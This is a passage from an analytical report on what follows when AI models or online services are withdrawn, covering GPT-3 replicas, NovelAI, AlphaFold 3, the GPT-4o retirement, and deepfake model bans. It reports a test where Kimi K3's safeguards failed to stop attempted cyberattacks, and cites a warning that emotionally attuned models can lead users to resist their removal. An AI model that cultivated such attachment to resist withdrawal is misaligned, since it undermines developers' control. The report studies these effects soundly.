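The closest ecological match is incumbent replacement, in which a rival lineage supplies the successor. GLM-5.2 was one new model from an established family. OpenAI and Xiaomi gained 1.6 and 0.8 points after launch week, which could be slight competitive release. Nothing in the traffic resembles an adaptive radiation. Because OpenRouter's total traffic kept growing, it is impossible to tell how many people stopped rather than switched.

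### The argument that the order helped open models

Critics of the order worried more about what customers had learned about American suppliers than about three weeks of traffic. Neil Shah of the research company Counterpoint told Gordon that the order would help Chinese open models grow. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected companies and governments to explore non-American models until Washington explained how it would judge future models. CEPA, an American policy institute, argues that the order made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly cut off their users. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar case about governments that fear depending on American AI.

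If these predictions are right, some use will move to models with less oversight. How much less depends on how people run the models. People who used GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter sent their requests to a company that could monitor and limit them, but the traffic data leave out anyone who ran the model privately.

Open models may also be easier to misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3 in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It completed a simulated break-in to a company's network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, but the researchers had switched off some of those models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. Someone who moved from Fable to a model like Kimi K3 would therefore have a less restricted but also less capable tool.

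The evidence for the critics' prediction is still mostly statements and product launches. Chinese models were gaining users well before the order, and the businesses in Ramp's data kept paying Anthropic afterwards. But governments may react more slowly and more strongly than businesses. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation, where the United States could deny other countries access to GPS. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though some of the countries involved were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Chinese open models are an uncertain safeguard, because Beijing could restrict future releases too.

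## Replacements that users and rivals built when developers restricted or retired a model

The suspension of Fable 5 ended before anyone had time to build a replica. Restrictions that developers impose themselves often last longer, so they better show what people build when they can't get the original. Researchers replicated GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 largely because they wanted models they could study and modify, whereas NovelAI and the services that imitate GPT-4o were created to sell people something a developer had just taken away.

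### GPT-3 and EleutherAI's open models

OpenAI launched GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in June 2020 as a hosted service with a waiting list. The company reviewed customers' products before they went live and could close their accounts. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. The public had never had the weights, so GPT-3 was restricted from the start rather than withdrawn.

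In July 2020 a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord set out to build an open equivalent. They called themselves EleutherAI and began by assembling a large collection of training text, the Pile. Their models then came out in stages:

- GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion weights, in March 2021
- GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June 2021
- GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022

None of these came close to the size of the full GPT-3. GPT-J performed about as well as a smaller version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-J scored 69.7 percent, the smaller GPT-3 70.3 percent and the full one 76.2 percent. The public could not download a model of the full size until July 2022, 25 months after OpenAI launched GPT-3, when the international research group BigScience released BLOOM.

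Other organisations provided most of the computing. Google lent the chips for GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied those for GPT-NeoX-20B. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that training the model took about 1,830 hours on 96 high-end graphics processors. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million.

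The replicas had far less oversight than GPT-3, since anyone could download them, and GPT-J's licence permits almost any use. GPT-4chan, the model that Hugging Face eventually blocked, was a fine-tune of GPT-J. Black and colleagues defend open release by arguing that outsiders need the weights of large models to do safety research. But another group was soon using the replicas to sell uncensored fiction.

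### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from the American company Latitude. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. In 2021, paying players could use a version that ran on GPT-3.

OpenAI found through monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon were generating sexual content involving children, and it told Latitude, the game's developer, to act. In late April 2021, Latitude began testing a filter against such content. Simonite (2021) reported in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that the filter also blocked innocent text, including a player's mention of an 8-year-old laptop. Latitude said its staff might read private stories that the filter flagged.

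The loss of privacy affected many more players than the filter was meant to target. One player found a security flaw in the game and used it to examine 188,000 adventures. According to Simonite, 31 percent contained words that suggested explicit sex. Most of the players who wrote these had probably done nothing the filter was meant to stop, but they now had reason to fear that strangers would read their writing.

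NovelAI opened to the public on 15 June 2021, about seven weeks after the filter appeared. Its developers came from AI Dungeon's player community, and its early models were fine-tunes of GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Subscriptions started at $10 a month. The company promised not to filter stories, and it encrypted saved ones so that its staff could not read them.

Although NovelAI is a hosted service, its owner had deliberately given up most of its power to monitor and limit what customers wrote. This was its main attraction for people leaving AI Dungeon. Other players installed KoboldAI, a free program that could run open models on a personal computer, where nobody monitored or limited what they wrote.

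NovelAI could launch so quickly because EleutherAI had already done the expensive work of training a language model, GPT-Neo, which it released about five weeks before Latitude introduced its filter. A year earlier, dissatisfied players would have had to use models such as GPT-2, which wrote much weaker stories. Some people were already using these weaker models. Latitude's founder had published the code of an early version of the game, and an unfiltered fork called Clover Edition was available well before April 2021.

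Latitude later replaced OpenAI's models with GPT-J and models from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, so for a time OpenAI had no control over the game whose players it had tried to restrain. It is unknown how many players moved to NovelAI or KoboldAI, or how many of those who moved wanted the content the filter was meant to block.

### AlphaFold 3 and its replicas

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins take when they combine with DNA, RNA or small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but did not publish the code or weights. Scientists could make predictions for noncommercial work on a free website, which at first limited them to ten a day. The site offered only a short list of small molecules, so a chemist could not use it to test a new drug candidate.

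Hundreds of researchers signed a letter objecting that, without AlphaFold 3's code, they could neither check the work nor build on it. DeepMind said it had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's drug business. Within days it promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November, after other groups had published replicas.

| Model | Developer | Release | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
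| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Noncommercial use only |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Noncommercial download at first, later any use |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | November 2024 | Noncommercial code; weights for academics who apply |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | Any use |

In its developers' own tests, Chai-1 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. On PoseBusters, a standard set of protein and drug pairs, it placed the drug molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in 77 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. *Benchmarking all-atom biomolecular structure prediction with FoldBench* (2025), a broader comparison, found AlphaFold 3 more accurate than the replicas in most categories, so the replicas were usable but inferior for some work.

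The developers had very different resources. Chai Discovery was a start-up that had raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI. According to MIT, a small university team developed Boltz-1 in about four months.

DeepMind's promise of a later release did not stop the replicas, probably because the release would still exclude companies. Boltz-1 came out six days after DeepMind's code and gave drug companies a model they could use. DeepMind can see every request to its website and decide which molecules to allow, but no outsider supervises a company that runs Boltz-1 on its own computers. However, many of DeepMind's restrictions protected a business, so losing them did not necessarily make anyone less safe.

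### The two removals of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI first removed it on 7 August 2025 but restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI says that after the second removal, on 13 February 2026, some organisations kept the model until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

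GPT-4o remained available through the API, but not in every version. OpenAI had been updating the model, and programmers could use the ChatGPT version under the name chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI removed it on 17 February. Wu notes that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. People who turned to the API after 17 February therefore got a slightly different version of GPT-4o from the one they had been talking to.

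Even this access is ending. OpenAI was due to switch off the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 23 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, a figure that makes the affected group look smaller than it was. The percentage appears to cover everyone who used ChatGPT, but OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could still choose it. In absolute terms, 0.1 percent of the roughly 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in October 2025 is about 800,000 people.

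### What the protesters wanted

Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from X, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. If 800,000 people were still using the model, fewer than 1 percent of them could have written these posts.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28 percent against 15 percent). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared reactions in Japanese and English, quotes people in both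 languages who felt they had lost a friend or companion.

Few protesters wrote about moving to another model. Wu found that alternatives were the main subject of 2.3 percent of the posts that were clear enough to classify. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 percent said nothing else was equivalent. Lai also found few stories of migration, and attributes this to how people thought of their companions. One user who had named a companion Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Someone who believes that has little reason to look for Rui at another company, so protest is the only option left.

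The 2.3 percent is not an estimate of how many people left, because a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o attracts those who are still fighting for it, and people who had settled happily elsewhere would have had little reason to post. Wu also excluded replies, where users are most likely to give each other practical advice. The classification is provisional too. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts, and has so far checked its consistency only for the reasons people gave, on a sample of 200 posts.

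Users' attachment to a model can also be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. A developer might then find a model hardest to withdraw when users' attachment is the reason for withdrawing it. According to Wu, OpenAI had said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o.

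### Where GPT-4o's users went

People who did nothing stayed with OpenAI, which moved their old conversations to newer models by default and switched Custom GPTs to the closest equivalent. OpenAI had also tried to build a substitute. It says users' complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with more personality and with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported days before the retirement that users were objecting partly to the newer model's colder personality.

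Some of the most attached users moved to Anthropic's Claude. PC Gamer found people on social media advising each other on how to move their AI partners, most often to Claude. One user had moved a companion called Rowan two months earlier. OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o, but the user did not want to wait for the company to remove it again. Others tried to recreate their companions on GPT-5. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes one member who knew of successful transfers but thought their own would be almost impossible.

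These moves involved little loss of oversight, because Claude and GPT-5 are both hosted. But the evidence for the move to Claude is a handful of social media posts, and nobody has published a count.

Imitation services fit the withdrawal thesis more closely. The best documented is just4o.chat, which launched in November 2025 to attract "refugees" from GPT-4o and lets them import their "memories", according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI retires GPT 4o amid clone and dependency concerns*. It launched three months after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o and three months before the second removal, while OpenAI's paying customers could still use the model.

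How much oversight such a service removes depends on the model behind it. If it passes requests to GPT-4o through the API, OpenAI can still refuse them or close the account, but users may escape some safeguards. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Because that switching was part of ChatGPT, a service using the API would probably not have it unless its owner built something similar. If the service ran an open model trained to sound like GPT-4o, OpenAI would have no control over it.

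Other users have kept campaigning. Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* reports that thousands joined an invitation-only Reddit group called r/4oforever. 凤凰网 reports that in October 2026, eight months after the retirement, one campaigner publicly proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights as an archive. He did not ask for the training data or methods, and argued that the release would mean OpenAI no longer had to keep running the model.

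In Wu's data, 976 posts asked for long-term preservation or independent use, only 3.5 percent of those that made any specific demand. Granting this demand would reduce oversight far more than anything GPT-4o's users are known to have done so far, because anyone could fine-tune the weights to be more flattering than the version OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

OpenAI also plans to retire a newer model, GPT-5.6. Users called the retirement "painful" and the model's successor inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026).

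### The Cursor cut-off that never took effect

OpenAI also planned to withdraw its models from one product, the coding tool Cursor, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave notice on 28 August 2026 and set the shutoff for 12 November.

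OpenAI extended access past that date and then, on 2 December, announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The case therefore can't show where users go after a cut-off.

If OpenAI had stopped supplying models to Cursor, it might have changed little. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor had offered Grok 4.5, a model it developed with SpaceX's AI division, on every plan since July. The most obvious substitute was therefore available a month before OpenAI gave notice. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Both options were hosted and supervised. OpenAI says the new agreement adds stronger protections around how people use its models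 and their output, so the threat of withdrawal may have increased OpenAI's oversight.

### Whether the substitutes would have come anyway

Researchers also replicate models that anyone can download, usually because the developer has withheld the training code or data. Google released the language model BERT with its weights in 2018, and nine months later researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington published RoBERTa, which they called a replication study. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 without its training code. The Chinese company DP Technology had retrained it as Uni-Fold by December, and an academic group released OpenFold the following June. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and about a week later Hugging Face announced a project to reconstruct the parts DeepSeek had not released.

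| Original | Were its weights public? | Replica | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | RoBERTa | 9 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Uni-Fold | 5 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | OpenFold | 11 months |
| GPT-3 | No | GPT-Neo, about 1/65 of the size | 9 months |
| GPT-3 | No | BLOOM, full size | 25 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | No | Chai-1 | 4 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | No | Boltz-1 | 6 months |

Restricting a model did not clearly make replicas appear sooner. The delays for restricted and unrestricted models overlap, and the longest was for a restricted model. The comparison is rough, because GPT-3 was far more expensive to train than BERT, and the teams that replicated AlphaFold 3 could reuse tools and experience from AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 was also partly restricted, since DeepMind barred commercial use of its weights until January 2022. A list of famous models also leaves out restricted ones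 that nobody tried to replicate.

Restriction affected what researchers replicated and why. EleutherAI formed to produce an open GPT-3, and its members would have had much less reason to spend two years on smaller models if OpenAI had published the original. But publication would have ended OpenAI's oversight of GPT-3 in June 2020. By keeping the weights private, OpenAI delayed a public model of that size by about two years. When a model is restricted from the start, replicas are evidence of how long the developer's control lasted, but they are not evidence that restriction led to less oversight than an open release would have.

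The AlphaFold 3 replicas also do not look like an adaptive radiation, because they did not descend from AlphaFold 3's weights and they all did much the same job. For users, they differed mainly in accuracy and licence terms.

NovelAI is better evidence that a restriction can produce a less supervised substitute. Clover Edition shows that people already wanted uncensored interactive fiction, and with GPT-Neo available, somebody would probably have sold it before long. But the filter gave NovelAI a ready group of angry customers, and the company built its service around their two complaints, that text was blocked and that private stories were read. Nothing comparable explains the timing of Chai-1 or Boltz-1. DeepMind's decision did not guarantee their developers a particular market, and they were competing in a field where replication was already routine.

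## What followed bans on deepfake models and the sites that shared them

Sexual deepfakes are AI-generated sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent. Most of the people targeted are women. Since 2018, websites, developers and governments have tried to suppress this use of AI while leaving the underlying general-purpose models available. Researchers have measured the results more closely than those of any other ban on AI models, especially after two removals in May 2025.

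### Reddit's forum and DeepNude

In late 2017, members of a Reddit forum called r/deepfakes were putting celebrities' faces into pornography. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that the forum had more than 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018 under public pressure. A site called MrDeepFakes opened a week later, and many of the forum's members moved there.

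The move from Reddit to MrDeepFakes reduced oversight. Reddit had rules and a reputation to protect, whereas MrDeepFakes existed to share sexual deepfakes and its owner was anonymous. The site officially allowed only celebrities as targets, but researchers found hundreds of cases involving private people. By November 2023 it held 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). It is unclear how much of this audience came from Reddit, or how large the Reddit forum would have become without the ban.

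DeepNude was an app that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. Its maker withdrew it in June 2019, days after journalists first wrote about it. Ding and colleagues put its active users at more than 95,000. People ran the app on their own computers, so copies remained. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 report that GitHub had been hosting DeepNude projects.

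Copies of DeepNude outlasted the original, but similar apps did not become a large business until later. Ding and colleagues link that growth to advances in generative AI in the 2020s, which made the apps easier to use and their results more realistic. DeepNude's withdrawal may have encouraged some people to save or modify it, but it can't explain why much better models arrived.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

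MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service, and data loss made it impossible to continue. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Nobody has confirmed that the law caused the closure. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told CBS News that the closure was "a moment to celebrate" and that the site had been the "central node" of this abuse.

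Other sites already hosted the same kind of material. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured activity on three of them from November 2024 to September 2025. Website A is a forum for sexual images with a section for deepfakes of well-known people. Website B is an image site where users label their posts by category. The third is an anonymous message board with a section where people ask others to find or make sexual images.

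Because the deepfake sections might have been growing anyway, the researchers used a method called synthetic control:

1. For each deepfake section, they collected weekly figures from the other pornographic sections of the same site.
2. They looked for a weighted mix of those sections that had closely followed the deepfake section before 28 April. A mix might be 60 percent one section and 40 percent another.
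3. They used the mix's later activity to estimate what would have happened in the deepfake section without the House vote and the closure. The gap between this estimate and the real figure is the estimated effect of both events together.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the events had targeted it. They treated the change as significant if the deepfake section departed from its estimate more sharply than any other section did. With 27 sections, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

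| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
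| Message board, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The message board had so few comparable sections that the lowest possible probability was 0.100. Two of the gaps are large relative to the size of the section. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, and the request section averaged roughly 10,000.

### Growth beyond displacement

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites, and that there was also clear net growth. Their main evidence for net growth is that each of the three sites had more activity in one year than MrDeepFakes had in seven. That comparison doesn't show growth, because the three sites may already have been larger before the closure. Website B also had 43,981 posts labelled "AI-generated", fewer than MrDeepFakes' 48,734 posts. It passes that total only if its "Fakes" and "Celebrities"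 posts count too, and a post labelled "Celebrities" may not be a deepfake.

The same data offer better evidence that activity grew rather than just moved. MrDeepFakes averaged about 130 posts a week over seven years. Even if all of those posts had moved to Website A, they would explain less than a fifth of the 737 extra posts a week there. Website A also gained about 2,550 more newly active contributors than expected in the 23 weeks after the vote, while only 1,880 people had ever contributed to MrDeepFakes.

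These comparisons are rough. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average in its last year, and some of its many viewers may have started posting elsewhere after it shut down. The researchers also counted anyone who posted after a two-month gap as newly active, so they could have counted the same person twice. Still, the people who had posted on MrDeepFakes were probably too few to account for all the growth on Website A.

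### How much better tools contributed

Better tools could explain some of the remaining growth, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the closure. The comparison sections contained other kinds of pornography, most of it not made with AI. A new AI tool would therefore increase posts in the deepfake section and leave the comparison sections almost unchanged, and displacement would produce the same pattern.

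The timing is consistent with this explanation. Posts on Website A began to diverge from their estimated level in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users expected the new law or were reacting to a British online safety deadline on 16 March. When they moved the start of the analysis to that date, the gap in posts stayed about the same, at 763 a week. An improved tool that spring could have produced the same pattern. On Website B, posts labelled "AI-generated" dipped until mid-June and then rose sharply, which is late for people who had lost their usual site in early May. However, the number of new contributors to that section rose straight away.

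Website B's labels are also hard to interpret. Posts labeled "AI-generated" increased, while those labeled "Fakes" did not change significantly. The "AI-generated" posts may show invented people, whom the law does not protect, but the researchers warn that users may have stopped using the more incriminating labels.

The message board met a different demand than MrDeepFakes did. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the request section and found that 86 percent asked for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private people, such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates. MrDeepFakes officially barred such targets, so people who wanted these images lost little when it closed.

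Better tools have caused rapid growth in deepfake models without any ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found a drastic increase in these models on Hugging Face and Civitai in August 2024. A stronger open-weight image model came out that month, nine months before MrDeepFakes closed. Tools also improved while Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro were collecting data. Within weeks of the Take It Down Act, Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reported that more services could now make short explicit videos.

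Easier tools may also have changed who is targeted. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from the same message board in early 2026. Of these, 55.8 percent targeted private people, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. They attribute the change partly to newer models, which need far fewer photographs of the person. Part of the difference must come from the choice of sites, because earlier studies covered sites that specialised in celebrities.

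Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading websites that make fake nudes received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4 percent more than six months earlier. This is evidence against a general boom, though private use, which these figures don't include, could have grown faster.

None of this evidence shows how much of the growth was due to tools. A better comparison would be AI-generated pornography of invented people, which depends on much the same tools but isn't covered by the law. Any growth seen only in deepfakes of real people would then be easier to attribute to the vote and the closure.

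### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai was the main public source of models that imitate particular people. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 models and other files on the site and found that 33,804, or 15 percent, were adapters built to imitate particular people. Civitai also ran a marketplace where users offered rewards for work they wanted done. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that most of those requests were for adapters, which buyers could use repeatedly and share.

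Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned AI models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily".

Users had already begun saving the models earlier that month, when Civitai indicated that its rules would change. The archiving sped up after the company gave uploaders a short period before it deleted anything. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the at least 50,000 that Civitai had deleted. More may survive elsewhere or on private computers.

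Casual visitors were much less likely to come across the copies on Hugging Face than the originals on Civitai, which had offered a public catalogue with names and sample pictures. Uploaders gave the copies generic names, apparently to hide what they were for, so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. Committed users could still replace most of what Civitai had provided.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) describes an earlier migration from Civitai, after the site tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large number of harmful models from Civitai appeared on a less moderated archive. But the archive collects models from other sites, so their makers may not have moved. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Only 4 percent of the harmful models in the whole study imitated real people, so these totals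 are weak evidence about the effects of the later ban.

### How many deleted models survive

Cui and colleagues report the highest figure for survival. They collected links to models shared on the message board and found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. Of the links, 98.7 percent led to a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63 percent had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

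The 63 percent figure is the share of surviving models people were sharing that had been deleted somewhere, not the share of deleted models that survive. Deleted models are likely to be overrepresented in it, because people have most reason to link to an archive when the original page has gone. Wang and colleagues counted harmful models of every kind on an archive, whether or not anyone was sharing them, and found that 997 of 8,318, or 12 percent, had been banned from their original site.

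404 Media traced a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, which is the closest figure to a survival rate and is a minimum. But survival matters most for the models people still want. If the 63 percent is typical of what circulates among people who make sexual deepfakes, deletion has not stopped them from getting many of the models they use.

### What Hugging Face removed

Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the re-uploaded models remained available on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite several requests for removal. The company changed its terms to require account holders to take steps to reduce misuse, in order to comply with Australian law, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025).

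In 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face had removed some deepfake tools after investigations the year before but still hosted many others. One user had more than a dozen tools targeting people in and around politics. Most of the users Transformer had identified in 2025 still had accounts, although some or all of their files were gone.

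In June 2026 the European organisation AI Forensics examined a different part of the site, the apps that run on Hugging Face's cloud service. It tested nine popular image-editing apps with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven undressed her. It then set up its own app, which recorded requests without producing images. Within a week the app received 1,081 requests, 73 percent of them sexual, although nothing marked it as intended for adults. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* adds that, of the apps AI Forensics audited, only 3 percent checked the images they produced.

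Because these apps run on its own service, Hugging Face could require all of them to screen their output. That policy change could restore much of the missing oversight without recalling any files.

### Whether the bans made abuse harder

Kamachee and colleagues make the best case that removal helps even when copies survive. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill who may give up if the tools become harder to find. The researchers compare this with online piracy, citing an estimate that removing pirated material from search results increases legal sales by 11 to 14 percent.

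The argument is convincing for someone who would have browsed Civitai, but many unskilled users never needed to, because they can upload a photograph to a website that does everything for them. The steady traffic to these websites suggests that the removals of May 2025 did little to reduce such use. Lakatos reports in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that even direct action against such services had closed only some of them, and the business as a whole adapted. Civitai's ban might still reduce the quality or range of what the websites offer if they relied on its models, but nobody has measured this.

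Closing MrDeepFakes may have limited viewing more than production. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and contributors but did not count viewers. The 43,000 videos are no longer together on one well-known site, which may help victims even if people are posting more elsewhere. Indicator counts the closure as progress against the spread of fake nudes but finds them as easy as ever to make.

In February and March 2026, after MrDeepFakes had closed, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 web addresses and found 88 sites with sexual deepfakes, including 38 dedicated to them, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). There is no comparable count from before the closure, so it is unclear whether the number rose. The 38 sites used hosting, email and other services from large, identifiable companies. MrDeepFakes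 closed after losing such a provider, so these companies may have power over the remaining sites.

Prosecutors have begun to seize the sites' web addresses. The US Justice Department seized two in June 2026, its first public seizure under the Take It Down Act (ThaiCERT, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Image Websites*, 2026). Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 more in September but acknowledged that many others were still operating. No one had been charged, according to Lane's *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (2026). No study has yet followed the users of these sites.

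### Relocation, release or radiation

After these bans, the same activity mostly continued on other sites. Members of r/deepfakes moved to MrDeepFakes, and Civitai users copied the site's banned models to Hugging Face. In both cases, there was less oversight than before.

Website A is the best candidate for competitive release, meaning the growth of an existing rival. It already hosted deepfakes of well-known people, so it was a close substitute for MrDeepFakes. But it began growing before MrDeepFakes closed, so the closure can explain only part of its growth. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that Website A honours requests to remove images, while Website B generally seems to. Victims therefore have less recourse on Website A, where the estimated increase was larger. It is less clear how much oversight was lost, because MrDeepFakes also had an anonymous owner.

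The many adapters that imitate real people resemble a non-adaptive radiation more than an adaptive one. They descend from a few widely used image models and each targets a particular person, but they all do much the same job. They had also multiplied before Civitai banned them, when better image models made adapters easy to produce. The ban deleted tens of thousands of adapters but left the underlying models in circulation, so people who knew how to make adapters could still make more.

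## What followed earlier shutdowns of software and online services

Courts, police and companies were closing online services long before anyone withdrew an AI model. Some of these closures are better documented than the deepfake bans, through records of Bitcoin payments, film sales and years of forum posts. Some closures drove people to services that were harder to control, while others led them to buy a legal product or build a successor that was better run than the original.

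### File sharing after Napster and Megaupload

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music directly from one another's computers, but the company's servers kept the index of who had which song. That made Napster easy to stop. After record companies won a court order, the company shut down the network in July 2001.

Napster's rivals were already running when it shut down. Gnutella, released in 2000, worked without a central index by having each computer pass search requests on to others. Kazaa, released in 2001, spread its index across users' machines. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded 3.05 billion files through the four leading alternatives in August 2001, compared with 2.79 billion through Napster in February, its busiest month.

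Napster's closure supports the claim that restriction leads to less oversight. A court could order Napster to block songs, but no company ran Gnutella. But Gnutella already existed when Napster closed, so the pattern is closer to competitive release, in which an existing rival expands, than to a burst of new forms. The lawsuit may have influenced Gnutella's design, since record companies sued Napster three months before Gnutella came out.

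The closure of Megaupload had a different result. Megaupload stored files for its users, many of whom shared links to pirated films. It accounted for about 4 percent of the world's internet traffic when the US government shut it down in January 2012. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) measured the effect on legal sales using major film studios' weekly figures for digital purchases and rentals in 12 countries.

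Danaher and Smith compared sales changes across countries where Megaupload had been more or less popular. In December 2011, about 2 percent of American internet users visited it or its sister site, compared with 17 percent in Spain. If the closure turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen most in countries like Spain, and they did. Before the closure, Megaupload's popularity had no such relation to sales trends. Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks.

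The study measured sales, so it doesn't show how many people found another pirate site. Cinemas may also have lost money. Tom's Hardware, in *Research: Megaupload Shutdown Impacted Box Office Sales*, reported early results from a study of 1,344 films in 49 countries. Box-office revenue fell overall, although some estimates were not statistically significant. Revenue rose for films shown on more than 500 screens. One possible reason for the overall fall is that people who pirated smaller films had been recommending them to friends who paid to see them.

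The availability of legal substitutes probably explains much of the difference between the Megaupload and Napster cases. In 2012 a former Megaupload user could rent the same film online within minutes. Napster's users had few legal ways to download popular songs until Apple opened its music store in 2003.

### How quickly illegal markets recovered

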